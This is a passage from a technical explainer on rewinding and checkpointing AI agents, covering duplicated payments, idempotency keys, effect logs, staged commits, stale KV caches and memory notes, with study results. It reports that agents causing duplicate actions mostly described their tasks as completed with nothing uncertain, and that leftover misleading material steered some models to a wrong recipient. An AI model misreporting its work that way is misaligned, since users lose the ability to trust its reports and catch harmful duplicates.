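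A deliberate rewind causes the same problem even if the harness saves everything on time. Crash recovery aims to lose as little work as possible, but a user who rewinds from turn 3 to turn 1 wants to discard work, and returns to a point before the email was sent. The record of the email therefore has to be stored somewhere the rewind doesn't change.

### Repeated actions and lost identifiers

Without such a record, the agent may repeat the action, which Wu and colleagues call effect replay. Or the rewind may remove an identifier that the agent needs to confirm, cancel or track what it did, which they call an orphaned effect.

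One rewind can cause both a replay and an orphan. In the cloud credential example, the agent's second request is a replay, and the first credential is an orphan. A person could find the orphan in the cloud provider's list, but would need a reason to look.

Wu and colleagues found unrecorded external effects in only 2.3% of their benchmark runs. They attribute the low rate mainly to the tasks, few of which made lasting changes through outside services. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the rate for agents that handle payments or email all day.

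### Does it matter whether the agent acts or records first?

A developer might try to avoid both errors by choosing whether the agent pays before or after it saves a record of the payment. Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 workflows (30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources). They injected a failure between the two operations and resumed from the latest checkpoint with the framework's own recovery mechanism. They counted a run as failed if the agent repeated an action that had already happened or skipped one that hadn't.

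| Order | Saved record after the failure | What really happened | Typical error | Failed runs, of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act, then record | Not done | The action took effect | The agent repeats it | 90 |
| Record, then act | Done | Nothing | The agent skips it | 93 |

These figures show that recovery almost always goes wrong when a failure falls in the gap. They don't measure how often such failures happen in practice, because the researchers placed one there every time.

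Whether the agent pays first or records the payment first, a crash can leave the harness unable to tell if the payment was made, because the payment happens at the bank, the record is in the agent's own storage, and no single operation changes both. If the agent pays first, the harness finds "not done" after a crash just before the payment and also after a crash just after it. If the agent records first, the harness finds "done" in both cases.

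The harness could save "payment started" before the call and "payment finished" after it. Finding only the first entry would be a sign that the outcome is uncertain, but somebody would still have to find out whether the payment went through.

The obvious way for an agent to find out whether a payment went through is to check the bank's list of recent payments. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well agents do this after a timeout, which, like a rewind, leaves them unsure whether a request took effect. The study ran nine recent models on tasks involving six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and graded each run against a log of what the services had done. When a service had carried out the request and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When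 the request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and sent it again, causing duplicates in 56% of runs.

Li also proved that checking can't solve this by itself. Suppose a request has timed out. It may never arrive, or it may arrive after the agent stops waiting. Until it arrives, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must at some point send it again, so it acts twice when the request was only delayed.

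Waiting helps if the delay has a known limit. When Li let the delays vary between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour before checking succeeded in only 84% of runs. When a service offered no list to check, the strongest models usually asked a human operator, and they caused fewer duplicates than when they could check an unreliable list themselves.

If the user rewinds the next morning, a check on the payment would be more reliable than one made just after a timeout, because the original request has almost certainly arrived or failed by then. Unlike a timeout, however, a rewind gives the agent no reason to check, because the restored conversation shows the payment as not yet made.

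### How idempotency keys work

Framework documentation commonly advises developers to make outside calls safe to repeat. The usual method is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and not act twice. Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, from the payment company's developer documentation, describes a procedure with four steps:

1. The client, meaning the program that requests the payment, generates a key and sends it with the request.
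2. Stripe processes the request and saves the result under that key.
3. If the connection fails, the client sends the same request again with the same key.
4. Stripe returns the saved result and doesn't make a second payment.

The client no longer needs to know whether its first request succeeded. Li proved that if a service acts at most once on each key, a client that keeps resending the same key until it gets an acknowledgement will cause exactly one action. Resending can't cause a second action because every request carries the same key, and the client doesn't stop before the service has acted.

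All this depends on the key staying the same. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random key for the transfer, and the bank sends the money. The agent then contacts another service to confirm the receipt, gets a malformed reply and crashes. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent makes the transfer again with a new key, so the bank treats it as a new transaction. Bob receives $1,000, and both transfers look legitimate in the bank's records because their keys differ.

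An ordinary payment program can avoid this by saving the key with the payment details and resending both. In the example, the restore removed the only part of the conversation that contained the key, so the model had to write a new request. Setting the model's temperature to zero makes it pick the most likely next token each time, but this doesn't guarantee identical text. Zheng and colleagues explain that rounding differences in the graphics processors can still change the output.

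One experiment used Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that detected duplicate transfers by their identifiers. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The test was small and covered only one model, but a stronger model wouldn't necessarily do better, because any model that has to make up a random identifier again after a restore will almost certainly make up a different one.

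A single-use approval can also look unused after a rewind, so the service that accepts approvals needs to keep its own record of the ones it has accepted.

Li's agents did much better with keys. When every service accepted keys, the agents attached one in 98% of runs with a fault, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the tests with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Only two retries changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both caused duplicates. These results probably differ from Zheng and colleagues' because the first request is still in the conversation after a timeout, so the model can copy its key, whereas a rewind removes the request.

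### Who should create the key?

The harness can solve this by creating the key itself and storing it, before the call, where a rewind won't affect it. Li recommends using one key for each intended action and having the harness attach it to every retry, replacing any key the model supplies. After a rewind, the harness would find the stored key and attach it to the model's new request.

The harness then has to determine whether the new request is the same intended action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identifier, the action's type and content, and the time period. If the restored agent requests the same transfer in the same words within the same period, the key matches. If the agent rewords the payment note or repeats the request in the next period, the key changes and the bank pays again. Leaving out the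 note and the time would cause the opposite error, because two separate payments of $500 to Bob would share a key and the bank would make only one.

The harness can't always tell from a request's text whether it is a repeat or a new request. Khan proved a related result about the command that resumes a paused agent. If the same command arrives twice, the second may be an accidental repeat, which should do nothing, or a deliberate request for a new branch, which should act again. Unless the command carries a marker that distinguishes the two cases, the framework can receive identical input in both, and even a framework that guessed at random would be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The same argument applies to a second transfer to Bob, so if the user wants one, the request has to include something that marks it as new.

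Keys also depend on what the service supports. The payment company PayMongo rejects a repeated request if its details have changed, according to the company's *Idempotent requests*. This prevents a second payment but leaves the agent with an error to interpret. PayMongo's keys expire after 24 hours, so if a user rewinds an agent two days later, PayMongo will process the request as new even if the harness resends the right key.

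Many services don't accept keys at all. In the standard version of Li's test environment, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one, which Li considered generous compared with many real services. Support can also vary within one product. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined a checkout protocol that requires a key in its ordinary web interface but not in its MCP version, where a repeated request can charge the customer twice and place a duplicate order.

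Automatic retries are dangerous with services like these. When Li added a layer that resent failed requests without involving the model, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Each time a reply was lost, the layer repeated the action before the model could check whether it had already happened.

### Returning the recorded answer

If a service accepts no keys, the harness can keep an effect log, a record of outside actions that is not rewound. Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a system that would record every irreversible tool call with its arguments, branch and response. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring fields that naturally change between runs, such as identifiers and times, and checking those that show the agent's intent, such as the amount and the recipient.

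If the agent asked again to send $500 to Bob, ACRFence would return the bank's original confirmation without contacting the bank. The agent would recover the identifier that the rewind had removed and could carry on as if it had just made the transfer. If the new call named a different recipient, ACRFence would block it, show the earlier entry and require an explicit new branch.

Zheng and colleagues tested the failure but hadn't yet evaluated an implementation of the remedy, ACRFence, and they warn that the comparing model could misclassify calls. Transfers are fairly easy to compare because the amount and the recipient are separate fields. It would be harder to judge whether a reworded email to the customer is a repeat or a correction. A log can also work without this comparison if the harness replays the recorded calls. According to Li, AgentRewind, the system from Zhuang and colleagues,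 treats outside calls as irreversible and replays them from its log.

An effect log has the same gap as a checkpoint. If the harness crashes after the bank has paid but before logging the response, the log has no response to return. Combining the log with a key helps, because the harness can log the key and the planned action before making the call, then send the same key again after a crash to get the bank's saved result. If a service doesn't accept keys, the harness can only mark the outcome as unknown and have somebody check.

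The log must also stop two copies of an agent from acting at once. Khan had two processes on separate machines resume the same paused LangGraph step, and both carried out its action in all 10 trials. When Khan made each process claim the step in shared storage before running it, only one process ran it each time.

### Holding actions back until the work is final

An email that the harness hasn't sent yet is easy to undo. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that delays some actions until the agent's work is final, or "committed". In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, since it can cancel them, and the agent receives the real booking confirmations. Atomix holds the email, and the agent receives only a notice that it is queued.

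If everything succeeds, Atomix accepts the bookings as final and sends the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested how often different methods let through emails that should not have been sent. They tested each method on 500 attempts in which the workflow had to be abandoned because of a failed tool, a timeout, outdated information, a rejected plan or a veto before the commit.

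| Method | Invalid emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Acting first and compensating afterwards | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method delivered the 500 valid emails in a separate set of runs, so Atomix didn't get its result by blocking all emails. Two other methods also let out no invalid emails, but developers had to write more code to use them with the email tool.

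As the last row shows, the protection depends on developers classifying each action correctly. Atomix also can't control a tool call that bypasses it. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, Atomix releases them one after the other, so the first may succeed before the second fails permanently. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software above the tools can't prevent this, because the outside services would have to support a joint commit. Their prototype runs as a single process, and they don't claim it guarantees that each action happens exactly once after every kind of crash.

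*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a whole task. It puts outside actions in an outbox, where each entry has an idempotency key and a status such as pending or released. Before releasing anything, it checks the whole task, including how earlier results contributed to each message. This can catch problems that checking each call separately would miss, such as a summary that includes a password from a log file.

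After a crash, pending actions stay in the outbox. Cordon resends an action it has already dispatched only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise it leaves the action for an audit or compensation. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its main test before they could do harm, but those workflows tested violations of security policy rather than rewinds. Chen and colleagues limit their guarantees to operations that pass through Cordon and whose effects it can observe.

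In the example session, either system could have held the email until the user accepted the work. A rewind to turn 1 would then only have to discard the queued message, and the customer would never see it. The agent would also need to tell the user that the email was queued, because saying "I've emailed the customer" would leave a false record in the conversation.

Staging doesn't suit every action. While the harness is holding a transfer, the agent can't check the receipt, because there is no receipt until the transfer goes ahead. The agent also can't test code against a new database structure before the migration has run, though a test copy of the database would solve that problem.

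### Making up for what has already happened

Once an effect has left the machine, the remaining option is a compensating action, which is a new action that cancels or makes up for the earlier one, such as a refund, cancellation or correction. Deployed rewind features mostly leave these actions to the user or developer.

Compensation doesn't restore the earlier state of the world. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and a customer who has read an email will still know what it said. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged. Other people may also act on the original effect before the compensation arrives.

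The agent also has to compensate for the right action. If it finds two identical charges after a rewind and has no record of either, it may refund the original, which the shop's order refers to, and keep the duplicate. Li's grading counts refunding the original as damage to an unrelated record, even though the customer ends up paying the right total. A log that links each charge to the request that caused it would let the agent choose the right charge to refund.

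Someone also has to notice the mistake before it can be corrected. In 90% of the 1,279 runs where Li's agents caused at least one duplicate, the final report described the task as completed. In 80%, it also listed no action as uncertain. A user who relied on these reports would have had no reason to check for a second charge.

After the example session returns to the end of turn 1, the user may be able to reverse the migration with a second one, if nobody has since added data that the old structure can't hold. The customer was also told by email that the work was complete, but the rewind has removed much of it. If the agent will finish a new version within the hour, it may be best to send nothing. If the work will take a week, the customer needs a correction, and the agent can write one only if somebody tells it about the first email.

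## Can an abandoned branch survive in the model's cache or memory?

Suppose the user in the example session rewinds both the conversation and the files from the end of turn 3 to the end of turn 1. The screen now shows c1, without the new timeout, the rename or the email. The transcript on screen is one of several records of the session, and the others may still contain turns 2 and 3.

| Record | What it contains | How an abandoned turn can remain or return |
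|---|---|---|
| KV cache | The model's stored results for text it has processed | A program shortens the transcript but keeps using the old cache |
| Summary | A short replacement for earlier messages | The summary covers the abandoned turn, so there is no separate message to delete |
| Session log | The full transcript, kept outside the prompt | The agent looks something up in the log, or the user resumes the old session |
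| Memory | Notes kept for later sessions | A later session loads a note from the abandoned turn |

In the Cursor leaks described earlier, the abandoned material reached the model as text, so a developer could have found it by reading the request. Material left over in a KV cache is harder to notice because it doesn't appear in the request.

### What the KV cache contains

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. In each of its layers, the model calculates three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. To process a new token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better a key matches, the more weight the model gives to that token's value. Hugging Face's *Caching*, from the documentation of the Transformers programming library, gives the calculation,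 which for token t amounts to:

output = softmax(qₜ · [k₁, …, kₜ] / √d) · [v₁, …, vₜ]

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1.

A token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so later text never changes its key or value. The program can therefore store the keys and values in a KV cache and add a new pair in each layer for each new token. Without the cache, the model would have to recalculate every earlier key and value at each step.

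The numbers cached for a token also reflect the text before it. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) found that models draw conclusions while reading a text and store them with later tokens. Changing only the cached entries for the original text therefore leaves the old conclusions in place.

This makes it hard to delete a passage from the middle of a conversation. As *KVEraser* (2026) explains, the cache stays valid up to the deleted passage, but the passage has influenced every entry after it. A rewind is simpler because it removes the end of the conversation. The model calculated the entries for c1 before turns 2 and 3 existed, so a program can keep those entries and drop the rest.

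### Two ways to reuse a cache

Many services reuse a cache only where it matches the text of the new request. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a page in the documentation for vLLM, a program for running models, describes one method. vLLM divides the text into blocks and identifies each block by its own tokens and all the tokens before it. After the rewind in the example, the request contains c1 and the user's new message. The blocks from c1 match, but the first block with new text doesn't, so vLLM processes the text from there on. The entries for turn 2 may still be on the server, but nothing in the request matches them.

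Claude Code sends the full conversation with every request. According to Anthropic, a rewind returns to an earlier part of the conversation that is already cached, so Claude Code doesn't have to build a new cache. OpenAI likewise reuses cached results only when the whole beginning of a request matches that of an earlier one.

A program can instead keep one cache for the session and give the model only the new message each time. The model's answer then depends on everything in the cache, including anything no longer in the transcript. If a rewind shortens the transcript but leaves the cache alone, the model processes the new message as though it came straight after turn 3.

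### Same text, different cache

*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether a leftover cache changes what an agent does. The agent had to send a confidential document to an approved recipient. During an attempt that the application later rejected, the agent received material naming a different recipient. The application then removed this attempt from the transcript and asked the agent to choose a recipient and send the document.

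The researchers compared four versions of this last step in 63 cases, one for each combination of seven open-weight models, three sources for the misleading material and three degrees of emphasis.

| Version | Already in the cache | Text given at the last step | Wrong recipient, of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cache kept | Instructions, task and rejected attempt | Final request | 25 |
| Cache rebuilt | Instructions and task | Final request | 0 |
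| Full restart | Nothing | Instructions, task and final request | 0 |
| Attempt left in the text | Nothing | Instructions, task, rejected attempt and final request | 25 |

In the first two versions, the text given at the last step was identical and didn't contain the wrong recipient's name. Only the cache differed, so it must have caused the change. To rule out an effect of the cache's length, Zhang and Yang also replaced only the wrong name in the rejected attempt with the same number of neutral tokens. None of the 25 wrong decisions remained.

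In all 63 cases, deleting the attempt from the transcript but keeping the old cache gave the same outcome as leaving the attempt in the text. The misleading material changed 7 of 21 decisions even in its most neutral form, which stated a recipient without any instruction.

Error rates varied widely between models. Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B chose the wrong recipient in all nine of their cases, Granite-3.3-8B in six and Qwen2.5-14B in one. Phi-4, Seed-OSS-36B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model never did. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the Granite and DeepSeek models both have about 8 billion parameters. In a separate test, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, chose wrongly in all nine cases.

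The 25 cases show that a rewind can restore the transcript without restoring what the model works from. But these models are small by current standards, so the cases are a poor guide to how often a leading model would act on leftover material.

Zhang and Yang define the missing condition. Let κ(c) be the cache that the model would build by reading conversation c from the beginning. The condition is that after a rewind to c1, the session's cache K is equivalent to κ(c1). If it is, the agent will make the same decisions as after a full restart, provided the model always picks its most likely next token. But correct decisions don't prove that the condition holds, because a model can decide correctly in every test while K still contains the abandoned turns. When the old cache was kept, all seven models failed the condition, but only four acted on the abandoned turns.

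A framework's own rewind feature doesn't necessarily help. When the researchers used LangGraph to return to the earlier point, its saved conversation no longer contained the rejected attempt. But the program running the model kept the session's cache, and the agent chose the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 cases across five models. LangGraph had restored everything it is meant to restore, which doesn't include the cache.

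### Which systems are exposed?

The problem can occur only if a session keeps its cache across the rewind. Zhang and Yang concluded from public documentation that two programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, are unaffected because they match the cache to the text of each request. Agents that reprocess the whole conversation each time are also unaffected. llama.cpp, a third such program for running models, keeps a session's cache but cuts it where the new request first differs, so the problem can occur there only if an application saves the old cache and reloads it.

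Applications are exposed if they use the Transformers library to carry a cache from turn to turn, which is a documented way to continue a conversation. Servers that store a cache for each session and add only the new text are also exposed. Developers who run a model on their own hardware therefore have more reason to check than those who use a hosted service.

Zhang and Yang recorded the behaviour of closed providers as unknown because outsiders can't observe their caches. Anthropic and OpenAI would both be exempt under the matching rules they describe. A rewind in Claude Code therefore shouldn't leave an abandoned turn in use, but this conclusion relies on Anthropic's documentation, not an independent test.

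### Three ways to repair the cache

After a rewind to c1, a program can repair the session's cache in any of three ways:

- rebuild it by having the model process c1 again
- truncate it to the length it had at the end of c1
- restore a copy saved at that point

Each method prevented every wrong decision in the 36 cases that used the four susceptible models. Rebuilding takes the most processing. Truncating avoids that processing but requires the exact position where c1 ended. Restoring requires a previously saved copy, which takes up memory.

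Clearing every cache on the server would also work, but it would slow down other users. Zhang and Yang estimated that on a server shared by 64 sessions, rebuilding one cache would add about 0.1 seconds, while rebuilding all of them would add 6.5 seconds in total.

Telling the model to ignore anything from a rejected attempt was less reliable. It reduced wrong decisions from 25 to 14 of 45, and made no difference to GLM-4-9B. Zhang and Yang say this is because nothing in the cache marks the material as rejected.

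If a provider hides its cache, Shah and Kathrotia suggest resending the prompt without any server-side state, or changing its first words so that no cached text matches.

### Summaries and session logs

When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code can replace the message history with a summary. Suppose it does this after turn 3 and writes, "The timeout is 60, the rename is finished and all tests pass." The harness can no longer remove turn 2 by cutting off the end of the conversation, so it has to return to the original messages or write a new summary of turn 1 alone. Deleting the timeout from the summary isn't enough if other parts depend on it.

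The original messages often still exist. Anthropic says that after a user chooses one of Claude Code's "Summarize" options, the originals stay in the session transcript and the agent can still refer to them. This helps the agent recover details the summary left out. But if a harness also keeps rewound turns in its log, the agent could search for "timeout", find turn 2, and have no way to tell that the user abandoned it.

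Shah and Kathrotia say a harness must either remove abandoned turns from the history or mark them, so that it can't load them again. Marking seems better because, after the rewind to turn 1, the log may be the only local record of the migration and the email, and anyone investigating a second email would need it. Shah and Kathrotia also recommend keeping any turn that supplied a memory note for as long as the note exists, so that people can trace the note to its source.

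### Notes that outlast the branch

Claude Code can write notes for itself based on the user's corrections and preferences, and Anthropic says Claude Code loads these notes at the start of every conversation. Suppose the user says in turn 2 that the service needs a timeout of 60, and the agent saves this as a note. The user then changes their mind and rewinds.

A conversation-only rewind leaves the note in place. Restoring the files as well removes the note only if the checkpoint covers it. Claude Code's checkpoints wouldn't cover the note if the agent had saved it with a shell command.

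A week later, a new session could find 30 in the settings file and 60 in its notes, and mistakenly change the file to 60. Nobody has rewound this session, so the user has little reason to suspect that an old rewind caused the mistake. Starting a new session usually gets rid of stale beliefs, but this one returns when the session reads the notes.

Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which memory systems that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Revoking the contradicted entries kept answers accurate. A rewind can also reverse facts, but the harness has to identify which notes came from the abandoned turns. This is difficult if the memory system has merged notes, because a single note might combine a correct fact from turn 1 with an abandoned decision from turn 2.

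Few systems can roll memory back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory and state in agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Removing a bad note doesn't undo the actions the agent took because of it. The survey points out that a system can repair those actions only if it recorded at the time which note led to them.

### Returning to an earlier memory

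*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo et al., 2026) describes a version-control system for an agent's long-term memory. The system is built on Google's ADK, whose own rewind covers only the session. Whenever the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem logs the change and saves a snapshot of the whole memory and a short description of what changed. The new snapshot becomes the current version, the only one the agent can read. A rollback makes an older snapshot current and removes the later versions.

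Each snapshot covers the whole memory, so a rollback can remove entries the user wants to keep. Suppose the agent saves the timeout of 60 in version 2, and another session saves the user's preference for short emails in version 3. Returning to version 1 removes both. ChronoMem has no branches that would let the user discard one and keep the other. It also doesn't undo changes in outside services.

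To test the system, Su and colleagues gave an agent a long history, asked it to return to an earlier point, and then asked questions as if nothing later had happened. They used two sets of conversations, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench, and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the models. The LoCoMo score, F1, measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

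| Method | LoCoMo, F1 | MemoryAgentBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to go back, memory unchanged | 0.9–2.8% | 0–1.2% |
| Same kind of instruction, with the full history in the prompt | 13.5–20.6% | 14.9–24.7% |
| Searching the memory for relevant passages | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% |
| ChronoMem | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% |

Su and colleagues attribute the very low scores in the first row to the difficulty of ignoring later information. That is probably only part of the reason, because models did much better when the prompt also contained the full history. Searching the memory is a fairer comparison, and ChronoMem did better than that with every model.

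ChronoMem's weakest part is finding the right version. A user can ask in ordinary language to undo a particular update, and ChronoMem searches its descriptions by keyword and by meaning. Its first choice was correct for only 20.5% of requests on LoCoMo. For MemoryAgentBench, the paper's table gives 33.4% and its text 39.4%. If ChronoMem goes back too far, it also removes the version the user wanted.

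ChronoMem also accepts an exact version number, which lets users avoid the search. A harness could supply this number automatically if it saved the current memory version with each conversation checkpoint. Rewinding to turn 1 would then also restore the memory from turn 1, although it would still remove any unrelated notes that other sessions had saved since.

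## How often do rewinds fail, and how much does each kind cost?

Individual bug reports show that rewinds can fail, but not how often or how much work is lost. Three studies from 2026 provide numbers. Zhuang and colleagues let an agent rewind itself and measured how many tasks it completed when the rewind left out the files, the conversation or a note about the failed attempt. Wu and colleagues restored random checkpoints in five existing systems and counted the mismatches. Hapuarachchi, in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected public reports from people who had used recovery features in real work.

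### An agent that can rewind itself

Zhuang and colleagues' system, AgentRewind, records every model response and tool call, and saves the workspace at each step in its own Git repository. A checkpoint pairs the conversation just before a model response with the files at that moment.

The agent decides when to go back, using two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier points, with a summary of what happened after each. The other returns to the point the agent picks, but requires the agent to write itself a note about the attempt it is abandoning, saying, for example, which ideas it has ruled out and what to try instead. AgentRewind then restores the files, cuts the conversation back to the same point and adds all the notes written so far.

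To test this, the researchers built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 checks that the agent can't see. When the agent submits its work, a program runs the checks in a fixed order and describes only the first failure. The agent can then revise its work and resubmit. A run succeeds when every check passes and fails if five submissions in a row have the same first failure. There is no limit on time or steps.

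In one task, someone has committed passwords to a repository, and colleagues have lost work because the branches containing it no longer exist. The agent has to recover the work and remove every trace of the passwords. Removing them involves deleting all commits that no branch points to, including the lost work. An agent that removes the passwords first therefore deletes the work too, and can get it back only by rewinding to before the deletion.

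Every task also has a solution that never rewinds, and the researchers confirmed that all 82 solutions pass. A rewind therefore helps only an agent that has already gone wrong.

The table gives the share of tasks completed with two models, averaged over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Carry on, with a guard model that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
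| Start over, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4, starting over with notes achieved more than half of AgentRewind's gain, and it needs no checkpoints beyond the original files. With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind completed more tasks than starting over did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

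The guard, a small model with 4 billion parameters, made GPT-5.4 much less successful. The harness also blocked an action whenever the guard's reply was unreadable. The result suggests that crude blocking can hurt performance, but it is weak evidence about approval by a person who understands the task.

AgentRewind's advantage was modest on the tasks that took the fewest steps and much larger on longer ones. It was also smaller outside MettleBench. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 78.7% by carrying on, 83.1% with AgentRewind, and only 70.8% by starting over, so discarding finished work can reduce the number of tasks completed.

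These comparisons don't give each strategy the same starting point, because an agent may get stuck in one run and not in another. Zhuang and colleagues therefore took 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure and made two copies of each, including the conversation and the files. One copy could only carry on, while the other could also rewind. Both received a message about the failure and a request to try something different. The agents that could rewind rescued 15 of the 50 runs (30%) and failed in the other 35, while those that couldn't rewind rescued 4 (8%).

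Asking an agent to undo its own work is unlikely to be a good substitute. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested whether computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs through the screen, could return to an earlier state through their own actions. Even the strongest agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had limited ability to do this. Explicit recovery strategies helped, but no agent recovered completely.

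### The cost of leaving something out

The most useful experiment for comparing kinds of rewind tested GPT-5.4 on the same 82 tasks with one part of AgentRewind removed at a time. In the table, "progress" means the average share of a task's checks that passed before the first failure.

| What the agent had | Tasks completed | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| No rewind | 62.2% | 81.4% |
| Joint rewind with a note | 87.8% | 94.3% |
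| Joint rewind without a note | 51.2% | 69.4% |
| Files-only rewind with a note | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| Conversation-only rewind with a note | 43.9% | 63.5% |

The agent completed about 15 fewer of the 82 tasks when it rewound only the conversation than when it never rewound. A conversation-only rewind leaves the damage in the files but removes the agent's record of it, as at (c1, w2) in the example session. An agent that carries on without rewinding still has that record.

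The agent had its note, but the note may not have helped it understand the files. Each version of the experiment changed only one setting, so the agent presumably received the same instructions about rewinding as in the full system. If so, it had no warning that the files had not been rewound.

Rewinding only the files was little better than not rewinding. The agent completed about three more tasks, which raised its success rate by 3.7 percentage points, but its average progress was lower. Across repeated runs without a rewind, the success rate had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the increase is weak evidence of any benefit. The researchers list no repeat runs for the versions with a part removed.

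Even a joint rewind did worse than no rewind when the agent had no note. MettleBench probably exaggerates this effect. The agent learns about a hidden check only from the response to a failed submission, and a rewind to before the submission removes that response. Without a note, the agent can submit the same faulty work again, and five such failures in a row end the run. Forgetting a failure would do less harm in a project where the agent can run all the tests itself.

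*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* supports this interpretation. The paper tested a similar system, called RIR, on 271 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The rewinds restored both the conversation and the simulated world. The paper tested these joint rewinds and notes separately, but didn't test rewinding only the conversation or only the files.

| Model | Neither | Notes only | Joint rewind only | Both |
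|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9% | 70.5% | 69.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 79.7% |

Here, a joint rewind without notes did slightly better than no recovery for all three models. In RIR, a separate reviewer decides whether to go back, and a selector picks the point to return to. Both could still use the notes when the acting agent couldn't, which may have prevented some repeated mistakes. In both studies, a joint rewind with a note did best.

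A note can also preserve a mistake. In one RIR run, the task was to put a clean cloth on a countertop. The agent picked up a hand towel, which filled its only free hand, so it couldn't pick up anything else. The simulator responded only "Nothing happens", and the failures were recorded in the notes as problems with the objects, including that the right cloth couldn't be used. The fourth rewind returned to the start, when the agent's hand was empty, but the agent picked up the towel again and kept avoiding the cloth because of the notes. It made nine rewinds and ran out of steps.

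Accidental conversation-only rewinds, the most damaging kind in the AgentRewind experiment, can result from a tool's documented limits as well as from the Cursor bugs described earlier. In some projects, OpenCode's undo command can roll back the conversation but can't restore the files, according to its documentation.

### How far do these results apply?

The agent chose when to rewind and where to return to, and it usually rewound because it was stuck. The results therefore apply best to escaping a failed attempt, and less well to cases where a user rewinds to try a different design.

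All the tasks also took place inside a workspace that AgentRewind could restore. Even the joint rewind could not have undone a payment or an email. There were also small gaps within the workspace, since AgentRewind doesn't save secrets files such as .env. When the workspace is itself a Git repository, as in two of the tasks, a rewind restores the files but not the commit history.

The rule for ending a run may have favoured rewinding. A run stops after five identical failures in a row, so an agent that goes back and fails a different check restarts the count and gets more attempts. There was also no equal limit on computing time, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from trying for longer.

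GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, and the two studies give mixed evidence on whether stronger models need rewinds less. AgentRewind raised the success rate by 25.6 percentage points for GPT-5.4 but only 17.5 for the weaker GPT-5.4 mini. RIR's average gain across three benchmarks instead fell from 7.8 points with the weakest model to 4.6 with the strongest. The choice of harness seems to matter less. With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind raised the success rate by 15.8 to 25.6 points in all three harnesses tested.

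### Mismatches at random checkpoints

Wu and colleagues studied the recovery features of existing systems by running 347 tasks on each of LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B, or 1,735 runs in total. Most tasks involved software, data or system administration on the command line. The rest involved databases, shell commands and a simulated household.

After each run, the researchers picked one of its checkpoints at random, restored it using the system's own recovery feature, and repeated later steps where a test required it. AI agents traced which steps depended on which files, messages and outside services, and looked for the five failures described earlier. A mismatch counted only if the affected state could make the task fail or change its outcome. One run could have several kinds of failure.

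| System (347 runs each) | Missing internal state | Inconsistent saved states | Changed outside world | Different behaviour on replay | Forgotten external effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| **All runs** | **67.2%** | **28.2%** | **11.4%** | **67.7%** | **2.3%** |

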